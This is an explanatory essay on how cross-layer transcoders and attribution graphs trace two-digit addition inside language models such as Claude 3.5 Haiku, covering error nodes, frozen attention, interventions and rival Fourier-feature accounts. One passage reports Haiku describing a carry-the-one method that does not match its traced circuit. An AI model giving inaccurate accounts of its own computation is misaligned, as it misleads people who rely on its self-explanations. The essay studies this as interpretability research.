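# What cross-layer transcoder replacement models leave unexplained in arithmetic computation

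## How an addition prompt is turned into an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to produce one output on one prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and its edges represent the effect of one piece on another. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the procedure and tests it largely on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

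One of the prompts is the sum "calc: 36+59=". The "calc:" prefix is included because 18L does much better with it, though Haiku does not need it. In the graph for this prompt, one group of nodes tracks the last digits of the two numbers, another tracks their rough size, and the two groups combine to produce the answer, 95. The graph looks like an account of how the model adds, but that does not show how much of the model's own computation it captures.

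Ameisen and colleagues drew the graph from a second model, which imitates the original with parts that people can more easily interpret. They corrected this second model, prompt by prompt, wherever the imitation fell short. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the cases they published are among these successes. What a graph can leave out depends on how the second model works, and explaining that takes some background on the original model.

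### What happens to the sum inside the model

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens: words, fragments of words, single characters. In this prompt 36 and 59 are one token each. The model looks up a vector for every token, its embedding, and that vector begins a running total known as the residual stream. Every token position has its own running total, and each layer of the network adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this (in slightly different symbols) as

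$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

where Attn is the layer's attention and MLP its multi-layer perceptron. Before each of these steps the model also rescales the vector, dividing it by a number that depends on the vector's own size. That number is the normalization denominator.

An MLP takes the vector at a single position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. It has no access to other positions, so no MLP can combine 36 with 59 until information about both numbers has reached the same position. The model has to produce the answer at the last token, "=".

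Attention does the transport. A layer has several attention heads, and each head has two parts. The query-key part, or QK circuit, decides where the head attends. It computes a query vector $q$ at the receiving position $t$ and a key vector $k$ at each position $t'$ that the head can draw on, and turns their products into weights that add up to 1. The output-value part, or OV circuit, decides what the head copies from those positions. In symbols,

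$$\alpha_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \Delta x_t = \sum_{t'} \alpha_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, x_{t'}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices of the OV circuit. The full set of weights $\alpha$ is the head's attention pattern. Once the pattern is known, the copying is linear: double the vector at 36 and its contribution at "=" doubles. The pattern itself is far from linear, since every weight depends on a product of two vectors and then on all the other scores through the softmax. Much of what follows turns on this difference.

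Most neurons in the MLPs are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to trace a sum through individual neurons. Researchers therefore train auxiliary networks that re-express the model's activity in features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often have a meaning people can name, such as "a number ending in 6".

### The cross-layer transcoder

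A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, with features in place of neurons. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does this for all the MLPs of a model together. Let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ that MLP's true output. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of the layer's features as

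$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ belongs to one feature and picks out the direction in the residual stream to which that feature responds. The product of row and residual stream is the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU passes this number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's imitation of the MLP output is then

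$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The sum runs over all layers up to $\ell$, hence the name "cross-layer". A feature that reads from the residual stream at layer 3 has a separate decoder vector for layer 3 and each later layer. In the simpler per-layer transcoder (PLT), only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ remains. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, uses the same equations with a constant bias vector added to each.

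Training minimizes two losses at once. One is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} - \mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

The other is a penalty on activity, summed over layers and over the $N$ features in each:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

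Here $\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a feature's penalty is close to its maximum once the feature is clearly active and hardly grows after that. The term therefore approximately counts active features. The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders to match.

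A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features per token, which makes the graph easier to read, but it also leaves more of the MLP output unreconstructed. Some reconstruction error would therefore remain even with perfect optimization. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest run for 18L, with 10 million features, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, with 30 million features, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. Both error figures are averages across layers and were not measured on sums specifically. They chose to show the addition graph for Haiku because its patterns are clearer, even though its transcoder has nearly twice the error. The open CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained in 2026 on two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance, so a gap of this general size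 is not unique to the 2025 work.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let features write to multiple layers because models often repeat and amplify the same information layer after layer, and a per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a new feature for every repetition. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed this path into features at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to follow and reduces the risk of losing the path at a missing link. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may really have worked in seven steps, in which case the shorter path has a different causal structure from the model's.

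### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build the replacement model by substituting the trained CLT's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ for the original model's MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ at every layer. They leave the other components unchanged and add no correction. The replacement model computes its own attention patterns and normalization denominators from the resulting residual stream.

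This is a hard test for the features because the CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives inputs already altered by its own earlier errors, which can compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's, and found 50% agreement for the largest 18L transcoder. They used text like that used in pretraining, and counted only cases where the original model was right with a confidence below 80%, a filter meant to remove trivial continuations. The figure is therefore a poor guide to agreement on easy text, and it does not directly measure agreement on sums. Barez and colleagues point out that it rests on a small model, short sequences and agreement in the top token alone. They also state, without giving a measurement, that CLTs are less faithful on arithmetic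 and complex reasoning than on factual recall.

Half is too low for anyone who wants to explain the original model and not its imitation. So for each prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt once and take three things from the run: the attention pattern of every head, every normalization denominator, and the true output of every MLP at every token position. The patterns and the denominators then go into the new model as constants. This is what frozen attention means: the heads still copy information from token to token through their OV circuits, but the QK circuits no longer compute anything, because the weights are already there. The MLP outputs serve to calculate a correction, one vector for each layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

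$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_t = \mathbf{y}^{\ell}_t - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}_t$$

This is the reconstruction error, and the local replacement model adds it to the reconstruction.

The resulting model matches the original exactly, in every activation and in the final output. Both models start from the same embeddings, and their first-layer attention weights are the same by construction, so the MLP and the CLT receive the same vector. The CLT features produce $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ and the correction adds $\mathbf{y} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}$, so the sum is $\mathbf{y}$ whatever $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is. The second layer therefore starts from the same residual stream in both models, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

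The local replacement model matches the original model's output however poor the transcoder is. If a CLT's decoder vectors are all zero, its reconstruction is zero everywhere and the correction equals the entire MLP output. The local replacement model then still answers 95 to 36+59 with exactly the original's probabilities, although no feature has contributed to the answer. A random CLT would produce the same match. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are sufficient to produce the sum. The 50% test does provide such evidence, because it uses the features without corrections.

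Ameisen and colleagues warn that exact agreement does not guarantee the same mechanism in both models. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The replacement model is "local" in the same sense, because the corrections and patterns recorded on 36+59 belong to that prompt. If someone changed the 59 to 58 and kept them, exact agreement would no longer be guaranteed. The corrections do make the account complete in a limited sense, because whatever the features fail to supply appears as an explicit entry. Lindsey and colleagues value these entries because they give a more precise sense of how incomplete an explanation is.

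Fixing the attention patterns and normalization denominators also leaves each feature's JumpReLU as the only nonlinear step in the model. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is addition and multiplication by known numbers, so one feature's contribution to another has an exact value.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node. An embedding node stands for a token of the prompt. A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token position. An output node stands for a candidate next token and carries its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. By default, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation of the method (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. An error node holds the correction $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_t$ for one layer and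 position.

Embedding nodes and error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. This is correct for embeddings, since the computation starts with the prompt, but for errors it is an artefact of the method. In the original model, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoders miss did depend on earlier activity, perhaps on the tokens 36 and 59. The local replacement model stores that part as a constant, so the graph cannot trace what caused it.

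An edge runs from a source $s$ to a target $t$ (here a node, no longer a position), and for a source feature its weight is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The formula takes the decoder vector that the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, carries it to the place where the target feature reads, and measures how well it lines up with the target's encoder vector. The source may write at several layers before the target, so the formula adds up the results. The matrix $J$ carries the vector and is a sum over all routes from the source's position to the target's. On each route, a step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through an attention head multiplies it by the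 head's OV matrices and the recorded attention weight $\alpha$. Routes through other features do not count toward this edge and appear in the graph as paths of two or more edges.

For an error node, the vector $\mathbf{e}^{\ell}_t$ replaces the activation and decoder, and for an embedding node, the embedding replaces them. Hanna and colleagues explain that computing every edge into a given target takes only one backward pass through the model, with the nonlinear parts treated as constants.

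The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

This follows from the structure of the residual stream. The target feature's input is a sum of contributions from embeddings, earlier features and errors, each of which arrives by a linear route. The dot product of the encoder vector with that sum equals the sum of its dot products with each contribution. In versions with bias vectors, a constant is added to the total. Without the error nodes, the two sides of the equation would not be equal.

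### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose the CLT has a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 together with another ending in 9. The traced circuit contains features like this. Suppose also that the feature is active at the "=" token, with a threshold of 2.0 and only four incoming edges, though a real feature would have many more.

| Source node | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight |
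|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "ends in 6", at the token 36 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Feature "ends in 9", at the token 59 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Embedding of "=" | – | – | −0.3 |
| Error node, at the token 59 | – | – | 0.9 |
| Sum (pre-activation) | | | 2.8 |

Each virtual weight includes an attention weight as a factor. Suppose a head at "=" puts an attention weight of 0.5 on the token 36, and the decoder vector of "ends in 6", after passing through the head's OV matrices, has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the attention weight on the token 59 is 0.4 and the corresponding dot product is 0.5, the virtual weight is 0.2.

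The pre-activation of 2.8 exceeds the threshold, so the target feature is active at 2.8. The two digit features are the largest inputs, so it is accurate to read the graph as showing a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 together, but this reading leaves out the error node, which supplies about a third of the total. Without the error node, the pre-activation would be 1.9 and the feature would be off. This step of the sum would therefore fail in the uncorrected replacement model, other things being equal. The edges show how much each input adds to the pre-activation, but the feature is active only if the total exceeds the threshold, so even a modest contribution from an error node can determine whether it is active.

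The 0.9 cannot be identified from the graph. It may be further information about the digit 9 that the CLT has no feature for, a signal that the text is a calculation, or a mixture of things with no simple description. Once the target feature is active, its outgoing edges carry the full 2.8. Someone who looks only at the last few steps before the answer sees a feature with a clear meaning pushing toward a number that ends in 5. The unexplained part is one step further back.

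Suppose a researcher switches off the feature "ends in 9" to see what depends on it. The graph predicts a pre-activation of 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, which turns the target off. In the original model, the 0.9 might also change, because the part of the MLP that the CLT missed may respond to the same information. It could fall too, or it could rise and keep the target active. The local replacement model keeps it at 0.9 in either case.

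The graph also leaves the attention weights unexplained. If the head had put a weight of 0.1 on the token 59 instead of 0.4, the edge from "ends in 9" would have been 0.25 instead of 1.0, and the error's edge would also have shrunk if it went through the same head. The attention weight therefore matters as much to the result as the feature's activation does, but it is not a node and no edge leads to it. The graph shows how strongly information about 59 reached the "=" token, but not what in the prompt made the head attend to 59.

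### Where something can be missing

Part of the computation behind the answer to 36+59 may pass through error nodes, as in the example. The size of this part varies with the prompt and the transcoder, and researchers have scores for measuring it.

Freezing attention also removes the reasons for the routing, which for some prompts are most of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the open Qwen-3 models, reports that in poetry, features for the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the end of the previous line, where it picks up the rhyme. An edge with fixed attention weights cannot express this effect, and the study supports it with separate evidence. For addition prompts, the corresponding question is how the "=" token comes to draw on both operands and keep them apart. The standard graphs have not changed in this respect since 2025. Draye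 and colleagues still freeze attention and list attention attribution as future work, though Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the features of language models, has announced graphs with attention features and QK tracing.

With roughly a hundred active features per token in 18L, a full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The published diagram of the sum shows a small part of that graph, after an algorithm has removed weak nodes and edges and researchers have grouped much of the rest by hand. Inactive features have no nodes even in the full graph, including where their inactivity was what mattered.

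The last gap is that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original, which would be true even if the errors were zero, the attention were explained and every edge were shown. Training the CLT to reproduce the MLP outputs doesn't ensure that it computes them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original, one that gives different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how well the two models' mechanisms agree, and they test for it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects in later layers.

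## The view that the graph shows how the model adds

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59 claim that their graph is partial but that the mechanisms in it are real. Their evidence is that changing those mechanisms inside the original model changed the answer in roughly the way the graph had led them to expect. Addition is a good place to judge this claim because most language models can add small numbers, and the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, so working out what a feature responds to takes much less guesswork.

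### Reading a feature from its operand plot

For most features, a researcher has to read many passages on which the feature is active and guess what they have in common. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues instead ran 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the "=" token. An operand plot shows one feature's results on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number on each axis. For these prompts, the plot fully describes when the feature is active and how strongly.

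The shape of the plot shows what the feature depends on. Stripes parallel to an axis mean that only one of the two numbers matters. For instance, a feature that responds to a second number ending in 9 gives ten parallel stripes. Diagonal stripes mean that the feature responds to the sum, since a+b is constant along one diagonal direction. A regular grid of isolated points means that the feature responds only when each number has a particular last digit, and a blurred patch means that it responds only when each number is roughly a certain size.

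The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is a lattice feature. It responds to the two digits in either order, so it covers at most 200 of the 10,000 addition problems. A feature for every sum ending in 5 would cover 1,000 of them.

The researchers also plotted each feature's direct effect on the possible answers, to check whether a feature that is active on sums ending in 5 also pushes toward answers ending in 5. They sorted the features by hand. Add-function features have stripes and depend on a condition on one of the numbers. Lookup-table features have points or patches and depend on a combination of conditions on both numbers. Sum features have diagonals. Others are active on nearly every sum, and the rest have odd patterns and less influence on the answer.

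### The path from 36 and 59 to 95

In the labels of the circuit, an underscore stands for any digit and a tilde means "approximately", so "_6" is a number ending in 6 and "~30" is a number near 30. The labels for 36+59 fall into two columns:

| Stage | Last digit | Size, at medium and low precision |
|---|---|---|
| Input features, at the tokens 36 and 59 | _6, _9 | 36, 59, ~30, ~59 |
| Add-function features, at "=" | add _9 | add ~57 |
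| Lookup-table features, at "=" | _6 + _9 | ~36 + ~60, ~40 + ~50 |
| Sum features, at "=" | sum = _5 | sum ~92 |

Separate input features represent each number's last digit, exact value and rough size. Attention then brings this information to the "=" token, where most of the computation happens. The last-digit path goes from "_6" and "_9" through the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9" to "sum = _5". Ameisen and colleagues draw the right-hand column as two further paths, one with medium precision and one with low precision, while the companion paper on Haiku describes a single low-precision path. In both versions, the size features lead to "sum ~92".

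The two results then combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model answers 95. "Sum = _5" fits 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 195, and "sum ~92" fits a range of neighbouring numbers, but 95 is the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The next closest, 85, is seven away, so the estimate of size can be several units off without changing the answer.

Children learn a different method at school. They add 6 and 9, write down the 5, and carry the 1 to add it to 3 and 5. In the traced circuit nothing is labelled as a carry, and the 9 in 95 comes from the estimate of size. Ameisen and colleagues found almost no features that represent the full answer before the very last layers. Until then the model has several partial results, each of which raises the scores of many possible answers, and 95 ends up with the highest score because all of them raise it.

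### Why the model needs a step in between

Even after the information about both numbers has arrived at "=", a single feature such as "sum = _5" cannot read it directly, so the model needs the lookup-table features as an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues explain this limit using what they call the parallelogram constraint.

A feature that reads the two operands directly has a pre-activation that is a sum of its inputs. One part depends on the first number, another on the second, and there may be a constant:

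$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Suppose such a feature is meant to detect sums equal to 5. It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Adding the two pre-activations and rearranging the terms gives

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold $\theta$, their total exceeds $2\theta$. The total on the right is the same, so at least one term there must also exceed $\theta$. The feature is then active on 1+3 or on 2+4, which equal 4 and 6. On the operand plot, the four sums are the corners of a square, and a feature active at two opposite corners must be active at a third. One step therefore cannot produce a clean diagonal stripe.

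A lookup-table feature does not run into this problem. For example, a feature that responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 should be active on 36+59 and 16+29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36+29 and 16+59, and the feature should be active on these too because the final digits are the same. It can be computed in one step, with a threshold that is too high for either digit alone to reach. A later feature can then detect all sums ending in 5 by adding up the lookup-table features for the digit pairs that produce a 5. There are five such pairs, ignoring order: 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 6+9 and 7+8.

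The argument also applies to estimating the size of a sum. One step can detect that a sum is at least about 90, because $u$ and $v$ can grow with the numbers, but it cannot detect that a sum is near 92, which requires an upper limit as well as a lower one. A feature active on both 20+72 and 72+20 would also have to be active on 20+20 or 72+72, whose sums are 40 and 144.

The actual "_6 + _9" feature accepts its digits in either order. By the same reasoning, a feature that reads directly from the operands and is active on both 6+9 and 9+6 would also have to be active on 6+6 or 9+9. Reading directly from the operands is therefore not quite enough even for the lookup-table feature. The circuit does have intermediate add-function features, such as "add _9", before the lookup step, and some of them merge a condition on the first number with the same condition on the second. The constraint alone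 doesn't establish whether the model solves the problem this way.

The constraint strongly supports the traced circuit because it applies to the original model's neurons as well as to the transcoder's features. Both pass a weighted sum through a nonlinear function. So if anything in the original model responds cleanly to a sum, something must have processed the operands first. The equation is exact only if the attention weights and normalization denominators are the same for all four sums. In a real model they are not, but the difference between the prompts would have to be sizeable to avoid the conclusion altogether.

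The constraint doesn't determine the kind of intermediate step. One possibility is a table of digit pairs. Another is a calculation on periodic codes for the two numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Evidence for the table has to come from examining and changing the model's internals.

### Suppressing parts of the circuit

The interventions take place in the original Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues first ran the model on 36+59 and recorded the output of every MLP. In a second run they replaced the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer with the recorded ones, altered so as to push against one group of features, or supernode. After that layer the original MLPs worked as usual, though attention patterns stayed as they had been in the first run. The researchers did not merely set the features to zero. They reversed their sign, so that a feature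 with an activation of 4 contributed as if it had an activation of −4. (The text of the paper describes this as the negative of the original value, while the caption of the chart gives a factor of −2.)

The clearest result is that the features in one column of the table above can be disrupted with little effect on those in the other. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features on either number, "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and the feature for sums ending in 95 all fell, while "sum ~92" stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed "~30" or "~59", the low-precision lookup features and the estimate of the sum fell, but the last-digit path did not change. This would be hard to explain if the model computed the answer in a single process and the transcoder merely described that process in two ways.

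Some of this agreement is expected, because with attention held fixed, a feature's effect on its immediate targets follows almost directly from the weights. Effects further along, especially on the answer, are more informative. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup-table features spread the model's answer over a range of about 5. This fits the proposed division of labour well, because if the estimate of size can narrow the answer to about five neighbouring numbers without the lookup features, knowing the last digit is enough to pick one of them. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answer over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues tentatively attribute to "sum ~92".

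The results for single digits are stranger. Haiku output 98 with high confidence when "_6" was suppressed, and 91 when "_9" was suppressed. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 98, since 9+9 ends in 8 and the size features could still supply the nineties, but it would not explain the 91, since 6+6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading much into the 98.

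The caution is justified, and not only because of the 91. The graph for 36+59 contains no node for "_9 + _9", since that feature was not active on the prompt. Someone who had only the graph could have predicted that suppressing "_6" would change the last digit and leave the rough size alone, but not that the new digit would be 8. The model also answered 98 even though 88 is closer to 92, so the size features must together favour something a little higher than the label "~92" suggests. Both answers, 91 and 98, stay in the nineties, as they should if the paths are separate. The experiments therefore support the overall layout of the circuit much better than a precise account of what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is suppressed.

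### From one sum to ten thousand

A graph for one prompt could in principle describe a route that the model takes for that sum and few others. To look for more general structure, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features, which do not depend on the prompt. They removed the source feature's activation and every route through an attention head from the edge formula, leaving the overlap between what one feature writes and what another reads.

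These global weights are usually hard to interpret. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so nearly any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together and the connection has no effect. Researchers call this interference. Ameisen and colleagues measured it for 1,000 features of 18L from graphs of addition prompts, using about 150 million tokens of text. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in that text.

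For addition, keeping only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums avoided most of the problem. Most of the remaining connections made sense given the operand plots of the features they linked. Features for a number ending in 5 received input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others whose digits give a 5. The lookup-table features also affected the output directly, so "_6 + _9" raised the scores of answers ending in 5 without going through a sum feature. The sequence in the graph for 36+59, from add-function features to lookup tables to sums, appeared across the whole range of two-digit problems.

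For 18L, the researchers published an interactive map of 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. The number is large for such a simple task, presumably because a model that adds by lookup needs many entries. There are 55 unordered pairs of last digits alone, before counting features for size. The original 18L gets 98.6% of these sums right, against 100% for Haiku. Its features belong to the same families as Haiku's but are less precise, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this may explain its lower accuracy. Both percentages are for the original models, so they do not show how many sums the features would get right without error correction.

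The global weights make it much less likely that the circuit is peculiar to one prompt. But they can't establish the whole route from operands to answer, because they cover only connections within one token position. This includes the steps at "=" but not how the two numbers get there. The weights also belong to the replacement model, so a pattern in them shows how the transcoder adds, and only indirectly how Haiku does.

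### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that the pattern is not a product of the transcoder, because they studied the neurons of language models directly, without one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", simple rules that each make some answers more likely without determining which one is correct. To identify the rules, they compared the sums on which a neuron is active with the numbers that its output promotes. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens 5, 005 and 05, and they classified it under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results with the pattern 005. Its ten most promoted tokens also include 948, 891 and 324, which have no obvious connection with either rule.

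Ameisen and colleagues found features that closely match the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues had found in neurons. The earlier study distinguished heuristics that depend on an operand from heuristics that depend on the result, and these correspond to the add-function and sum features. Both groups found rules of high and low precision, rules that depend on a number's size, and rules that depend on its remainder. The two studies are not fully independent, since Ameisen and colleagues borrowed the idea of operand plots from the earlier study and had its categories available when they sorted their features by hand. But neurons are parts of the original model, so a transcoder's training cannot have put the heuristics there.

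The two studies overlap less on the lookup-table features, which matter most for the traced circuit. Ameisen and colleagues add these features to the earlier picture, along with the connections that turn the bag of heuristics into what they call a "graph of heuristics". The 2024 study supports the kinds of parts at the two ends of the circuit. The evidence for the lookup-table step in the middle is the parallelogram constraint, the global weights and the interventions.

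### The same feature outside arithmetic prompts

In the companion paper, the Anthropic researchers looked through ordinary text for places where Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature was active. Many had no plus sign and did not look like arithmetic. A feature that stood for "6 plus 9" only after "calc:" would be weak evidence of how a language model adds in general.

One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each observation had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the current one had begun at minute 6. The feature was active where the model had to predict the end, at minute 45. Another was a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 per row, in which the entry after $26,880 began with 35. In both cases the next number involved adding a 6 and a 9, although the text didn't ask for addition.

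The most surprising examples were academic references. The feature was active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. Predicting 1995 therefore involves adding 59 and 36, the two operands of the original prompt. The researchers also traced this prediction and found five of the features from the simple arithmetic graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

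The researchers then suppressed the lookup-table feature, which had little direct effect on the predicted year but changed the prediction through its effect on the sum features. When they put a "_9 + _9" feature in its place, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the 98 that came from suppressing "_6" in the original sum, where they had to explain an unexpected digit afterwards. They already knew the meaning of the inserted feature from the operand plots, and the last digit changed to 8, the last digit of 9+9. The test also took place in a setting very different from the prompts used to label the feature.

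The circuit can also supply an intermediate result. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 push toward the answer 9, as they would in a plain sum, but they also feed features that use the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help Haiku multiply the 9 instead of giving it as the answer. These examples do not explain how Haiku recognizes that a page of references or a column of costs calls for addition, or how it determines which numbers to add. The researchers leave that question to future work.

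### How Haiku describes its own method

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in an ordinary conversation. It answered 95, and the graph for that answer contained the same input, add-function, lookup-table and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt. When the researchers asked how it had got the result, Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

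The model's explanation of how it adds is the school method, which does not match the circuit. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever weight changes made its predictions of numbers more accurate. Training did not require its explanations to describe how it adds.

The example has become a popular illustration of how little a language model's account of itself may have to do with what goes on inside it, but that inference depends on the graph. The account matches the circuit on the last digit, where 6 and 9 give a 5, and differs on the carry and the tens. Concluding that Haiku does not carry requires assuming that no carrying happens in the computation the graph leaves out. The researchers did not test for a carry directly, but their interventions make a hidden one less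 plausible, because suppressing the last-digit path left the answer in the nineties. If the leading 9 had depended on a carry from 6+9, one would expect damage to that path to push the answer into the eighties at least some of the time.

### What the researchers concede

Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits only a partial description of the model's computation. Error nodes are one reason, and another is that the circuits for addition prompts leave out features they consider boring but necessary, such as those that detect that the text is a math problem. Because of such omissions, they chose not to measure how far the highlighted circuits suffice to produce the output. They also at first mislabeled a "_6 + _9" feature as "sum = _5", when they had only examples of text to go by.

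## The view that the computation runs on a periodic number code

Ameisen and colleagues found a table of digit pairs at the step between reading 36 and 59 and detecting their sum. On a rival account, language models store every number as a set of positions on circles and add two numbers by combining the positions. If so, the labels in the traced circuit could all be correct, but the graph would still list individual cases without showing the rule they follow.

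### Numbers on circles

A clock face shows the hour as an angle and keeps no record of how many times the hand has gone round. Any whole number $n$ has a place on a circle of this kind. If the circle's period is $T$, the coordinates are

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

With $T=10$, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 map to the same point, so the circle encodes only the last digit. With $T=2$, it encodes only whether the number is odd or even. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, after Fourier analysis, which splits a function into waves.

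*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) finds Fourier features in the embeddings of number tokens. Models that learned addition from scratch were less accurate than pre-trained ones, and giving them only the pre-trained models' number embeddings fixed the problem.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes a related code in which each decimal digit has its own circle. Levy and Geva trained probes, small separate models that read a property from a network's internal vectors, on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Probes that read one digit at a time in base 10 recovered all the digits of a number 91% and 92% of the time, while probes that read the whole value from a single circle succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases. Levy and Geva then moved digits to the opposite side of their circles in Llama.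 On the prompt "375+0=", for example, moving the tens digit should change 375 to 325. Depending on the digit, Llama gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, so Llama does use these circles, but it probably also represents the number in another form that the edit did not change.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a periodic pattern proves little by itself. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained several networks on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could sort the embeddings by last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It stayed at chance on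 those of an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. The peak shows that the average embedding differs from one last digit to another. If numbers with the same last digit vary too much along the directions in which those averages differ, the groups overlap and no linear probe can separate them.

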